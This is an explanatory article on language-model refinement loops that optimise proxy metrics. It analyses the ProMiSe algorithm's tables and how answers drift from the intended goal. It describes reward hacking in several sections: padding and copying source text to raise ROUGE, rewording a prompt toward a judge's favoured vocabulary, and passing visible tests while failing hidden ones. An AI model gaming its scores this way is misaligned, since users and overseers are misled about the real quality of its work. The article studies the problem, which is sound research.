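# Language models that refine their outputs against proxy metrics, and how the results can drift from the intended goal

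## The refinement loop, its scores and its goal

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and it uses this ability to write replies to prompts. Its first draft of a summary, an essay or a piece of code is often not the best it can produce. Developers therefore put it in a refinement loop, in which an automatic scorer repeatedly rates the draft and the model revises it in response. The output's true quality is how well it does what people want, but establishing that takes human judges or careful testing, which are too slow and expensive to use in every round. The loop instead uses a proxy metric, an automatic score that stands in for true quality. Raising the score improves the output as long as the score and true quality rise together. They don't always, and continuing to revise for a higher score can then leave the output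 no better or make it worse.

### One turn of the loop

A refinement loop has a generator, the model that writes and revises, and an evaluator, which scores the output. The evaluator can be a formula, a program, another model, or the same model under a different prompt. The generator writes a draft, the evaluator scores it, and the generator revises it using the score or comments as feedback. A rule then determines whether the new version is kept and whether the loop repeats.

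A public notice reads "The bridge will close on Monday for six weeks while engineers replace the deck," and a model summarises it as "Repairs will shut the crossing for a while." Suppose the score is the share of the notice's fourteen words that appear in the summary. This draft has four of them (will, the, for, while), or 29%. Given feedback to use more of the source's wording, the model returns "The bridge will close on Monday for six weeks." That has nine of the fourteen, or 64%, and is a much better summary because it tells readers when the closure starts and how long it lasts. The rule keeps this version. But after another round of the same feedback, the model may copy the whole notice, which scores 100% but is no longer a summary. Or it could insert "not" after "will", which would make the summary false but leave the score at 64%.

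Real loops differ mostly in their feedback and in that final rule. Pan, Saxon and colleagues observe in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods, that a bare number is easy to plug into a procedure but gives little help with what to fix, while written comments can point to a specific error. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model rewrite passages to reverse their sentiment, and it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When the task was to make code run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so how much the comments matter depends a good deal on the task.

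The Self-Refine loop runs for at most four rounds, can stop early on a signal in the feedback, and returns the last draft. *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback* (Ramji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the ProMiSe algorithm, which is more cautious because it replaces the current answer only if enough of the metric scores have gone up.

Another procedure, best-of-n, involves no revision. The model answers the same prompt n times independently, the evaluator scores all n answers, and the highest-scoring one is the output (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). With n equal to 1, this is ordinary generation, and a larger n means more selection by the score. Many refinement loops use best-of-n at each turn, sampling several candidates and carrying one forward.

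### The scores

The oldest scores count shared words. ROUGE measures how much of one text's wording, usually a reference's, reappears in another. ROUGE-1, used in the bridge example, counts single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, mainly measures the share of short word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short.

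Metrics that count matching words give no credit for synonyms. BERTScore instead compares words using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to each word based on its meaning and context. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "shut" gets partial credit for matching "close".

Several kinds of score come from trained models. A factual-consistency checker such as WeCheck, one of the metrics in ProMiSe, estimates whether a source document supports what the output asserts; in principle it should catch the stray "not". Learned translation metrics are trained on human ratings and predict the rating a new translation would get. A reward model gives any output a number that predicts human preference, and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*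 (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this combines many qualities into one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting that tended to win approval during training can earn reward by itself.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted, often with a rubric, to score or compare outputs. It needs no special training, but outputs are then refined toward one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's biases. Unit tests are short programs that run code on fixed inputs and check the results, and the score is the fraction of tests that pass. They check the cases they cover exactly, but don't show whether the code works in other cases.

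### Feedback from outside and from the model itself

All of these scores can supply external feedback, which comes from outside the generator. The clearest example is a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs. It writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In self-feedback, the generator criticises its own work. An LLM judge can provide either kind, because it may be a separate model or the generator itself given a second prompt.

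*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness of self-feedback as circularity. If a model makes an error because it doesn't know something, asking it to look again will not supply the missing knowledge. External feedback has a different weakness, which is that the model can receive an accurate error message and still misidentify the cause of the error.

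The present form of the loop grew out of self-feedback, in which a model criticises its own output. Earlier refinement methods usually trained a separate model to revise outputs. Self-Refine (2023) needed only one model and three prompts, for drafting, criticising and revising. It reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, measured partly by human preference. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose above five points when an outside source flagged wrong answers.

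Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision without outside feedback could lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. When the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The models could revise well enough but were bad at identifying which answers needed revision.

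That finding has held up in part. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems and graded each answer against a checklist. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points. When told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Because those items were also the grading criteria, this result is stronger evidence that the model can follow instructions than that its answers became better overall.

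Unaided revision does better where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on Boolean satisfiability problems, logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. Across five models, revision changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of these puzzles, and in up to 13.25% of questions on the study's reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

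Even exact external feedback does not guarantee success. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After every draft, a program reported each remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between these extremes, size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B averaged only 56.0%.

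Unlike in most loops, the rules that produced the feedback in this design also defined success. The score and the goal were therefore the same, and the model could fail only by not acting on the feedback. The strongest models now hardly ever fail that way, and their results depend much more on whether the score measures the right thing.

### Revising an answer and revising a prompt

The loop can also improve a prompt that a developer plans to reuse, rather than a single output. This is typically a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every user's request. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a prompt optimiser called GEPA for this. One model does a batch of tasks under the current instructions. A second model reads the answers and their scores and proposes new instructions. If these raise the average score on the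 same batch, GEPA tests them on a separate validation set and adds them to a pool of candidates for later rounds.

The stakes differ, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains. A misleading trick that a loop finds while revising one answer may spoil that answer. The same trick in a shared prompt affects every later answer the prompt governs. On the other hand, a prompt is a text, and a developer can read it, compare it with the previous version and go back. (Reading it is not the same as knowing its effects, since a one-line change can alter behaviour a great deal.)

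### Two ways to measure reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy metric without a matching gain in true quality. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the program may choose among all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, this condition holds only in degenerate cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant.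 Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in theory, so the definition is not much help in deciding whether a particular loop has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more usable definition, which requires that the proxy was a reasonable stand-in to begin with and states a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

Experimenters have mostly settled on one of two measures. Some take the proxy gap, which is the proxy score minus a measure of true quality on the same scale. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compare an LLM judge's scores for essays with human scores under the same rubric. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on the tests the agent could see. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way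 round, so in their notation an inflated score gives a negative gap.)

Other researchers require the true reward to fall. Biddulph and Carroll count behaviour as reward hacking only if it increases the proxy and decreases the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues look for a "hacking threshold", a setting beyond which true reward declines while the proxy keeps rising. Going past this threshold is also called overoptimisation.

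The choice affects how much hacking a study finds. If the proxy rises and true quality falls, the gap between them has to widen. The reverse does not follow, because a gap can also widen while true quality stands still or even improves. From the same data, then, a count of widened gaps will be at least as large as a count of falls. Some invented scores out of ten, for an output before and after refinement:

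| Proxy score | True quality | Proxy gap | Has the gap widened? | Has true quality fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 9 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 → 9 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 → 9 | 5 → 4 | 0 → 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 → 9 | 5 → 7 | 2 → 2 | No | No |

Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, human scores for GPT-3.5's essays dropped in the last round while the judge's scores stayed high, which is hacking on either measure. With GPT-4, the judge again scored the essays too high, but human scores were rising by the later rounds, so there was a gap but no clear opposite trend. Wahi reports that changing a working prompt to adopt the judge's favoured vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at identifying defects did not change. It is hard to call this anything but hacking,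 but a study that looked only for falls would have missed it because nothing got worse.

The gap between the proxy score and true quality also has problems as a measure. It can exist before any refinement. If a judge always awards two points too many, the gap starts at two, even though the judge ranks every output correctly. The gap can also come from ordinary error. In SpecBench, a program with a bug in the way its features combine will pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones, just as a program that had memorised the visible answers would. Finally, subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if they share a scale, whereas a fall in a score is visible whatever its units. Wahi recommends reporting the proxy and true quality separately, and subtracting the gap that existed before refinement from the gap afterwards.

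## How the ProMiSe algorithm refines answers with external metrics

ProMiSe (Proxy Metric-based Self-Refinement) uses one set of automatic metrics to guide revisions and a partly different set to evaluate the results. Its published tables therefore give some idea of how answers change as their proxy scores rise. Ramji and colleagues released it in February 2024, when refinement worked with large models such as GPT-4 but mostly failed with small ones, which were bad at criticising their own answers. ProMiSe replaces this self-criticism with metric scores, so the model only has to write and revise answers.

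The model receives a document, such as a government web page about disability benefits, along with a conversation, and must use the document to answer the user's latest question. Each question has a reference answer written by a person, which is used only for grading and is not available to the refinement loop.

### From several drafts to one answer

The designer begins by naming the principles that a good answer should follow. Ramji and colleagues chose specificity, faithfulness to the document and relevance to the conversation, and matched them with four proxy metrics:

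| Proxy metric | Principle | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the document's words that appear in the answer | Specificity | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L between answer and document | Faithfulness | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L between answer and conversation | Relevance | 0.05 |
| WeCheck, the factual-consistency checker | Faithfulness | 0.5 |

ROUGE-L depends on the lengths of both texts. If L is the number of words in the longest sequence they share, and a and d are their lengths, then

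ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + d)

Identical texts score 1. A short answer compared with a long document scores close to 0 even if it quotes the document verbatim, which is why the thresholds are so small.

The model first writes N drafts. Every metric scores every draft, and the algorithm picks the draft with the most first places:

y⁰ = the draft y that maximises Σₜ 1[y has the highest mₜ of all drafts]

Here mₜ(y) is the score of answer y on metric t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. If the chosen draft y⁰ scores at least the threshold τₜ on every metric t, the algorithm returns it unrevised.

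Otherwise the model writes one revision for each principle, because small models do better with one instruction at a time. The prompt contains the document, the conversation, the current answer, and three examples of a worse answer rewritten into a better one. It doesn't include the scores, so the metrics influence the text only by selecting among the revisions. Each round is therefore a small best-of-n with a different prompt for each candidate.

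The algorithm picks one of the revisions by counting first places again. If this revision reaches all the thresholds, the algorithm returns it at once. If not, the revision faces a weighted vote against the answer it would replace:

Σₜ wₜ · 1[mₜ(new) ≥ mₜ(old)] > λ

The weights wₜ set how much each metric matters, and λ is the total a revision has to exceed. The algorithm discards a revision that fails the vote and starts the next round from the old answer. The loop ends when an answer reaches every threshold or the rounds run out.

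Three details of these rules affect the results. The vote doesn't account for the size of a change, so a gain of 0.001 on one metric can cancel a loss of 0.4 on another with the same weight. An unchanged score counts as an improvement. The threshold check comes before the vote, so the algorithm can accept a revision even if most of its scores have dropped, as long as every score is still above its threshold.

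In the experiments with both kinds of proxy, the ROUGE metrics together counted as one vote and WeCheck as the other, with λ set to 0.5. The paper doesn't report the weights, the number of drafts or the maximum number of rounds.

### A library question

Suppose the document is a 400-word library guide that includes the sentence "You can renew a book online up to three times unless another reader has reserved it." The user asks "How often can I renew a book?", and the reference answer is "Up to three times." The ROUGE scores in the table below come from counting words, assuming the guide never uses the word "once", and the WeCheck scores are invented.

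| Answer | ROUGE-1 recall, guide | ROUGE-L, guide | ROUGE-L, question | WeCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: "Up to three times." | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Draft: "You can renew a book once." | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Round 1, more specific: "You can renew a book online once." | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Round 1, more accurate: "You can renew a book up to three times." | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
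| Round 1, more relevant: "You can renew a book." | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Round 2, more specific: the guide's whole sentence | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

The false draft ranks above the true one because it shares more words with the guide and the question. This puts it first on all three ROUGE metrics, while its very low WeCheck score affects only one of the four rankings. But it misses three thresholds, including WeCheck's, so it goes on to revision.

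In round 1, the "more accurate" revision ranks first on the most metrics. It falls short of 0.05 on ROUGE-L against the guide, so a vote decides whether to accept it. Each metric has a weight of 0.25, so the three scores that rose give the revision 0.75, and the one that fell adds nothing. This total is above 0.5, so the revision is accepted. The loop has replaced a false answer with a true one and could reasonably stop here.

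The algorithm continues because the answer missed a threshold. In round 2, the model copies the guide's whole sentence, which meets every threshold. The algorithm returns it without a vote, although the score for relevance to the question has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35.

The false draft has a ROUGE-L score of 0 against the reference answer, the round 1 answer 0.62 and the final answer 0.40. The score falls in the last round even though that round adds useful information about online renewal and reservations. Suppose the guide's next sentence is "Fines are ten pence a day," and the model had added this to the round 1 answer instead. The result would also have reached all the ROUGE thresholds, and presumably WeCheck's, since the guide supports every word. Its ROUGE-L against the reference would be 0.42, so neither the proxies nor the reference score would show that this addition was less useful.

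### Thresholds as a stopping rule

A threshold limits how much a refinement loop optimizes its score. Unlike plain best-of-n, ProMiSe stops as soon as an answer meets the threshold, and it leaves many answers unrevised. This should protect good first drafts, which refinement can easily make worse.

The faithfulness threshold of 0.05 in effect sets a minimum answer length that grows with the document. If an answer of a words is a verbatim quotation from a document of d words, its ROUGE-L is 2a / (a + d), which reaches 0.05 only if a is at least about d/39. With the 400-word guide, every answer of ten words or fewer fails, however good it is. The reference answers in QuAC, one of the two test sets, average 12.57 words, and a quotation of that length would fail against any document longer than about 490 words.

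Ramji and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several on 2,038 development questions and comparing the automatic grades, without asking people which answers were already adequate. Raising WeCheck's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 made little difference to the grades. They present this as an advantage because users can then set the threshold by how often they want answers revised. The strictest setting, with all four proxies and WeCheck at 0.8, raised similarity to the document the most (from 44.47 to 47.00) and lowered ROUGE-L against the reference the most (from 23.79 to 23.35), but this is weak evidence of a trend because it is only one of five settings.

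Some outputs may also never reach the threshold. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites decompiled code (source code that a tool has reconstructed from a finished program) until it scores 0.75 for readability. Fifty-three of the programs, about a quarter, never reached that score. The source code also needed manual repair before it would compile, which a readability threshold does not ensure. To keep such loops from running indefinitely, designers usually add a limit on rounds. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a summarisation loop, allows at most three.

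### What the experiments found

Ramji and colleagues tested two openly available models, Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and Llama-2-13B-Chat (13 billion). They used 10,204 questions from MultiDoc2Dial, which are about documents such as government web pages, and 1,000 questions from QuAC, which calls for shorter answers. They ran each model with the ROUGE proxies alone, with WeCheck alone, and with both.

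The grading used five automatic metrics. ROUGE-L, BERTScore recall and plain recall compare the model's answer with the reference answer. Plain recall is the share of the words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. K-Precision and BERTScore K-Precision compare the model's answer with the document. K-Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the document.

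On MultiDoc2Dial, most scores rose slightly. With Flan-T5 and both kinds of proxy, recall rose from 33.68 to 35.58 and K-Precision from 81.56 to 83.13, while ROUGE-L barely changed (22.30 to 22.38). Llama-2 made similar gains, but its ROUGE-L fell from 20.36 to 20.06.

One much larger gain is probably a copying error. For Llama-2 with WeCheck alone, the paper reports BERTScore K-Precision rising from 34.33 to 40.68. That starting value is almost the same as the one in the row for the ROUGE proxies, and in a repeat with three examples in the drafting prompt, refinement raised the score only from 39.20 to 39.51.

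GPT-4 then compared Flan-T5's first and final answers wherever the two differed. It preferred the final answers with every set of proxy metrics on a random quarter of MultiDoc2Dial. The paper calls QuAC with WeCheck alone a "relative outlier" and explains that a short correct answer can get a lower WeCheck score than a longer wrong one.

Refined text was also useful as training data. The researchers used Flan-T5 to generate thousands of dialogues from the MultiDoc2Dial documents, then trained Llama-2 on them, either with the unrefined answers or with the refinements included. Without training, Llama-2 had a ROUGE-L of 21.11. Training on 8,000 dialogues raised this to 24.63 with the unrefined version and 26.13 with the refined version, while recall was 34.21 and 39.49, respectively. Training on human-written data raised ROUGE-L much further, to 55.32, and adding the 8,000 refined dialogues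 to that data raised it only to 55.40.

### Why the reference score fell on QuAC

On QuAC, ROUGE-L against the reference answer fell in all six settings, and BERTScore K-Precision against the document rose in all six.

| Model and proxies | ROUGE-L, reference | Recall, reference | BERTScore K-Precision, document | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, ROUGE | 41.57 → 40.00 | 44.87 → 45.77 | 43.31 → 46.06 | 17.40 → 20.46 |
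| Flan-T5, WeCheck | 37.01 → 34.99 | 40.21 → 38.61 | 48.82 → 49.69 | 18.19 → 19.07 |
| Flan-T5, both | 38.20 → 35.85 | 40.78 → 41.21 | 48.44 → 50.91 | 17.79 → 21.49 |
| Llama-2, ROUGE | 31.36 → 29.23 | 42.86 → 43.63 | 40.79 → 42.87 | 29.61 → 33.41 |
| Llama-2, WeCheck | 29.83 → 28.70 | 39.22 → 37.62 | 46.64 → 47.79 | 27.73 → 27.39 |
| Llama-2, both | 28.85 → 26.76 | 38.54 → 39.64 | 46.59 → 48.05 | 28.74 → 32.58 |

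The declines look small because the averages include answers that refinement didn't change. With Flan-T5 and both kinds of proxy, only 224 of the 1,000 answers changed. If the counts and the averages come from the same run, an average drop of 2.35 points across all the answers means an average drop of about 10.5 points among the changed ones.

Ramji and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE-L to the refined answers being longer, since the metric penalises answers that are longer than the reference. They also call the increase in length marginal, and conclude that it is unlikely to be the only reason for the gains on other metrics. But the average length, like the average score, includes the answers that refinement left unchanged. An increase from 17.79 to 21.49 words over all the answers means about 16.5 extra words for each of the 224 that changed, which is more than a whole reference answer.

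The added length is enough to explain the fall in ROUGE-L in this setting. With an answer of 17.79 words and a reference of 12.57, a ROUGE-L of 38.2 corresponds to a shared sequence of about 5.8 words. Adding 16.5 words that match nothing would lower the score by 13.5 points, to about 24.7, whereas the actual drop was 10.5 points. This is only a rough check, because it treats averages as if they were one typical answer. Recall, which does not penalize length, rose slightly. This suggests that the refined answers kept what they had in common with the reference and added other material.

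The extra length probably comes from both the ROUGE proxies and the prompts. Every further word from the document raises ROUGE-1 recall. In the prompt for specificity, the three example revisions lengthen answers of 11, 7 and 9 words to 22, 23 and 19 words.

With WeCheck as the only proxy, answer length explains much less of the drop in ROUGE-L. Refinement changed only 65 of Flan-T5's answers, and ROUGE-L fell by about 31 points per changed answer. The added words would account for roughly 11 of those points. Recall also fell by about 25 points per changed answer, which added words can't cause. Llama-2's answers became slightly shorter here, but its ROUGE-L and recall still declined.

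With a single proxy, the rules never accept a lower score, so WeCheck's score rose in these cases while agreement with the human answers dropped sharply. This is the strongest sign of real drift in the paper, and it fits the paper's explanation of the GPT-4 outlier. A checker that measures only whether the document supports a statement does not penalize a true statement that answers a different question.

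### What happened when the proxies disagreed

WeCheck's main job alongside the ROUGE metrics should be to stop revisions that copy words from the document but lose accuracy. A further analysis in the paper shows how often the two kinds of proxy parted. On the 2,038 development questions, Ramji and colleagues sorted Flan-T5's refinements by which proxies had gone up, and listed the average change in two of the grades:

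| ROUGE proxies that rose | WeCheck | Cases | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | rose | 110 | +2.21% | +8.23% |
| 2 | rose | 45 | +0.25% | +1.57% |
| 1 | rose | 59 | +1.18% | −0.66% |
| 3 | fell | 195 | −1.40% | +5.67% |
| 2 | fell | 50 | +0.07% | +4.25% |
| 1 | fell | 32 | +3.37% | +2.16% |

WeCheck fell in 277 of the 491 cases. In by far the largest group, all three ROUGE proxies rose and WeCheck fell. This was also the only group in which ROUGE-L against the reference fell. Averaged over the three rows, ROUGE-L rose by about 1.5% when WeCheck rose and fell by about 0.6% when WeCheck fell.

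The ProMiSe paper presents the table as support for its proxies, because improvement on more of them generally went with better grades. That reading is fair for BERTScore recall, which rose in five of the six groups. But the table also shows that the loop often accepted revisions that its only trained checker scored lower. Some of these revisions will have reached every threshold and skipped the vote. Others could have won the vote on ROUGE alone, if ROUGE had more than half the weight.

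The table shows only the direction of each change, so readers can't tell a small drop from a large one. A drop in the WeCheck score from 0.98 to 0.95 probably means nothing, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 may mean the answer now contains an error.

### Better answers or only longer ones

The higher grades against the document are not enough to show that the refined answers were better. The loop had selected for words shared with the document, and two of the five grades measure roughly the same overlap. Using related metrics both to shape outputs and to evaluate them is called metric interference. Ramji and colleagues wanted to avoid it and wrote that the proxies should not directly optimise the final metrics, but a model that copies more of the document will tend to score well on both sets of metrics.

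Human-written answers do not look much like the documents. Training Llama-2 on human-written data more than doubled its ROUGE-L against the reference but lowered its BERTScore K-Precision against the document from 40.05 to 31.38. Training on refined dialogues instead raised K-Precision to 46.98. At least on MultiDoc2Dial, closeness to the document and closeness to what a person would write are different targets, and the proxies measure the first.

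An earlier study with human ratings points to the same weakness. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), the source of ProMiSe's recall and K-Precision metrics, found a correlation of about 0.50 between human ratings of faithfulness and K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that occur in the document. The correlation was −0.14 for the share of the document's words that occur in the answer, which is nearly the same as ProMiSe's proxy for specificity. The study also supports the ProMiSe paper's point about length. Of 448 answers that people judged correct but that scored 0.3 or less for word overlap with the reference, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. However, the study describes its preferred metrics as "easy to hack", since copying the entire document gives perfect K-Precision.

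GPT-4's preference for the refined answers is the best evidence in ProMiSe's favour, because GPT-4 judged whole answers and was not used in the refinement loop. But LLM judges can favour longer answers, and on MultiDoc2Dial, too, refinement lengthened the answers it changed by about 16 words on average with both kinds of proxy. The prompt told GPT-4 not to let length influence its judgement, but the paper doesn't compare answers of similar length, so it is unknown whether the instruction worked.

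Ramji and colleagues used no human judges, and they concede that human evaluation would have strengthened their case. A longer answer with the same recall and a lower ROUGE-L could contain a useful condition, like the one about reserved books, or an irrelevant fact, like the one about fines. None of the five metrics distinguishes between these, and a biased judge might approve of both. A few people comparing the 224 changed QuAC answers with the originals could have determined in a day or so whether the additions were useful. Without that comparison, the evidence for drift is fairly good when WeCheck is the only proxy, but inconclusive for the combination of proxies that Ramji and colleagues recommend.

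### What later methods changed

The closest successor to ProMiSe, by the same first author, is STaPLe, which replaces the hand-picked principles with ones the model proposes itself (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025, *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*). STaPLe compares the model's first answer with a reference answer and leaves it unchanged if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.4. Otherwise, the model looks at the reference, suggests 16 principles that might bring its answer closer, and writes a revision for each without seeing the reference again. STaPLe keeps the best revision only if its ROUGE-L score is strictly higher than the first answer's, whereas ProMiSe could accept a revision with a lower score.

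A score that compares the output with a human-approved answer is also harder to raise by copying from a source document. But STaPLe needs a human-approved answer for every question, so it can't run while a model serves real users. Instead, it produces training data, and the trained model then revises its answers without an external score.

The evaluation improved too, with a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that corrects an LLM judge's verdicts for answer length. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 26.9% to 35.6% after three rounds of training, then fell to 33.4% after the fourth. Granite-3.1-8B also fell in the fourth round, while Qwen2.5-7B kept improving. Longer answers alone therefore don't explain the gains, though the judge is still a model.

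Another way to build the skill of revising into a model is to have it revise while it is still writing. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) takes this approach because prompted self-correction is unreliable.

Some loops from 2026 keep an external score but measure the goal separately. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) deals with translating ordinary-language statements into a formal language that a theorem prover can read. The proxy is the prover's acceptance, which never falls from one round to the next for the version the loop keeps. Because the prover can accept a formula that differs in meaning from the original statement, the study also reports how faithfully the meaning is preserved, a measure for which ProMiSe has no equivalent.

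*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) addresses the problem of a biased judge. Models from one family both wrote and scored the study's research ideas, so the researchers had outside models judge 72 of the ideas without knowing which method had produced them. The outside judges confirmed that refinement raised the ratings, but on average they ranked the simple approach of refining every idea above the study's main method. The researchers call this a check on their benchmark, not a replacement for expert review.

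*APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises scientific papers to suit a rubric for predicting their impact. Its improvement score is the revised paper's predicted impact minus the original's, and both predictions come from that same rubric. A positive score shows that the system can satisfy the rubric, but not whether the paper is better.

Experts can also replace the metrics. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), specialists comment on a set of answers, and a model uses their comments to revise the answers. To guard against padding, the prompt tells the model to check whether an answer already has a suggested feature before adding it. In a variant that requires less expert effort, the experts only vote for the best answer, and the model works out why it won. The researchers warn that the model may then rely too much on its own general knowledge of the field,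 which can be wrong.

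## How well automatic metrics match human judgement, before and after they guide the output

ProMiSe's developers assumed that an answer with better scores would be a better answer, and they had no people check. That assumption can fail even when a metric ranks ordinary outputs much as people would, because the metric may lose some of that agreement once a system uses it to pick high-scoring outputs. The best evidence on this comes from machine translation, which has good metrics and an annual competition with professional human raters.

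### Metrics that nobody is optimising

Before testing its summarisation loop, *LLM-ReSum* compared 14 automatic metrics and three LLM judges, all fairly small open models, with human ratings. The ratings covered more than 1,500 summaries from seven datasets of news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. The study used no reference summaries, so metrics like ROUGE compared each summary with its source document.

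The rank correlation τ measures how well a metric agrees with human raters. It is the share of all item pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a complete reversal. At 0.5, the metric and the raters agree on three pairs out of four.

The table gives some of the results. SummaC, like WeCheck, is a factual-consistency checker. The last column shows the majority vote of the three LLM judges.

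| Dataset and quality | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SummaC | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval), accuracy | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| News (SummEval), coverage | −0.21 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| News (SummEval), coherence | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| News (SummEval), fluency | −0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Scientific papers, accuracy | −0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
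| Government reports, accuracy | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Government reports, coverage | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.46 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Reddit posts, accuracy | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-L matched human judgement reasonably well on the accuracy of news summaries and the coverage of government reports, but it tracked coherence almost not at all. On the patents, some models copied long phrases from the document, which earned high ROUGE scores but low human ratings for clarity. The same weakness let ProMiSe's answers score higher by copying.

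BLEU did much worse. The Arxiv set of scientific papers has summaries from twelve systems, and the correlations seem to compare those systems' average scores. If so, BLEU's τ of −0.61 means it put 53 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order for accuracy. A likely reason is its penalty for short outputs. The papers are about 28 times as long as their summaries, so the penalty makes BLEU mostly a measure of length, and longer summaries have more room for mistakes.

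A metric can correlate well with human judgement and still be useless as a target. The best conventional predictor of coherence in the news summaries was the Dale–Chall formula (τ = 0.53), which rates a text as harder to read if it has longer sentences and more unfamiliar words. Repeatedly revising summaries to raise that score would make them harder to read, and there is no reason to expect them to become more coherent.

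The LLM judges were clearly the best evaluators of the news summaries, but not of the long documents. The paper attributes this to the documents' length, which it gives as about 27,000 words. However, it also gives an average of 105 words for the XSum news summaries, which are single sentences, so these lengths are probably in characters. The long documents would then have around 4,500 words, which the judges could easily read in one go, so length can't be the full explanation. On patents, two ways of combining the judges' scores achieved a correlation of 1.0 for accuracy, but this is less impressive than it looks because it comes from ranking at most six systems.

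Ranking whole systems is easier than ranking individual texts, because errors partly cancel out in an average. On the Reddit posts, where the comparison seems to be between individual summaries, no metric or judge got above 0.38 on any quality. A refinement loop involves the harder task, since it chooses between versions of one text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports a similar difference in a competition for translation metrics. Large language models were strong at ranking translation systems, while metrics with access to a human reference did better on individual passages.

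Translation metrics that learn from human ratings are generally much better than BLEU, but they still miss some errors. *M^2PO* (2025) gives an example from German in which one translation leaves out two words, "nur" (only) and "restentleerte" (emptied of residue), and another makes a smaller omission. MetricX and CometKiwi, two leading learned metrics, both scored the first translation higher. It was fluent, and the metrics penalized the missing words too little.

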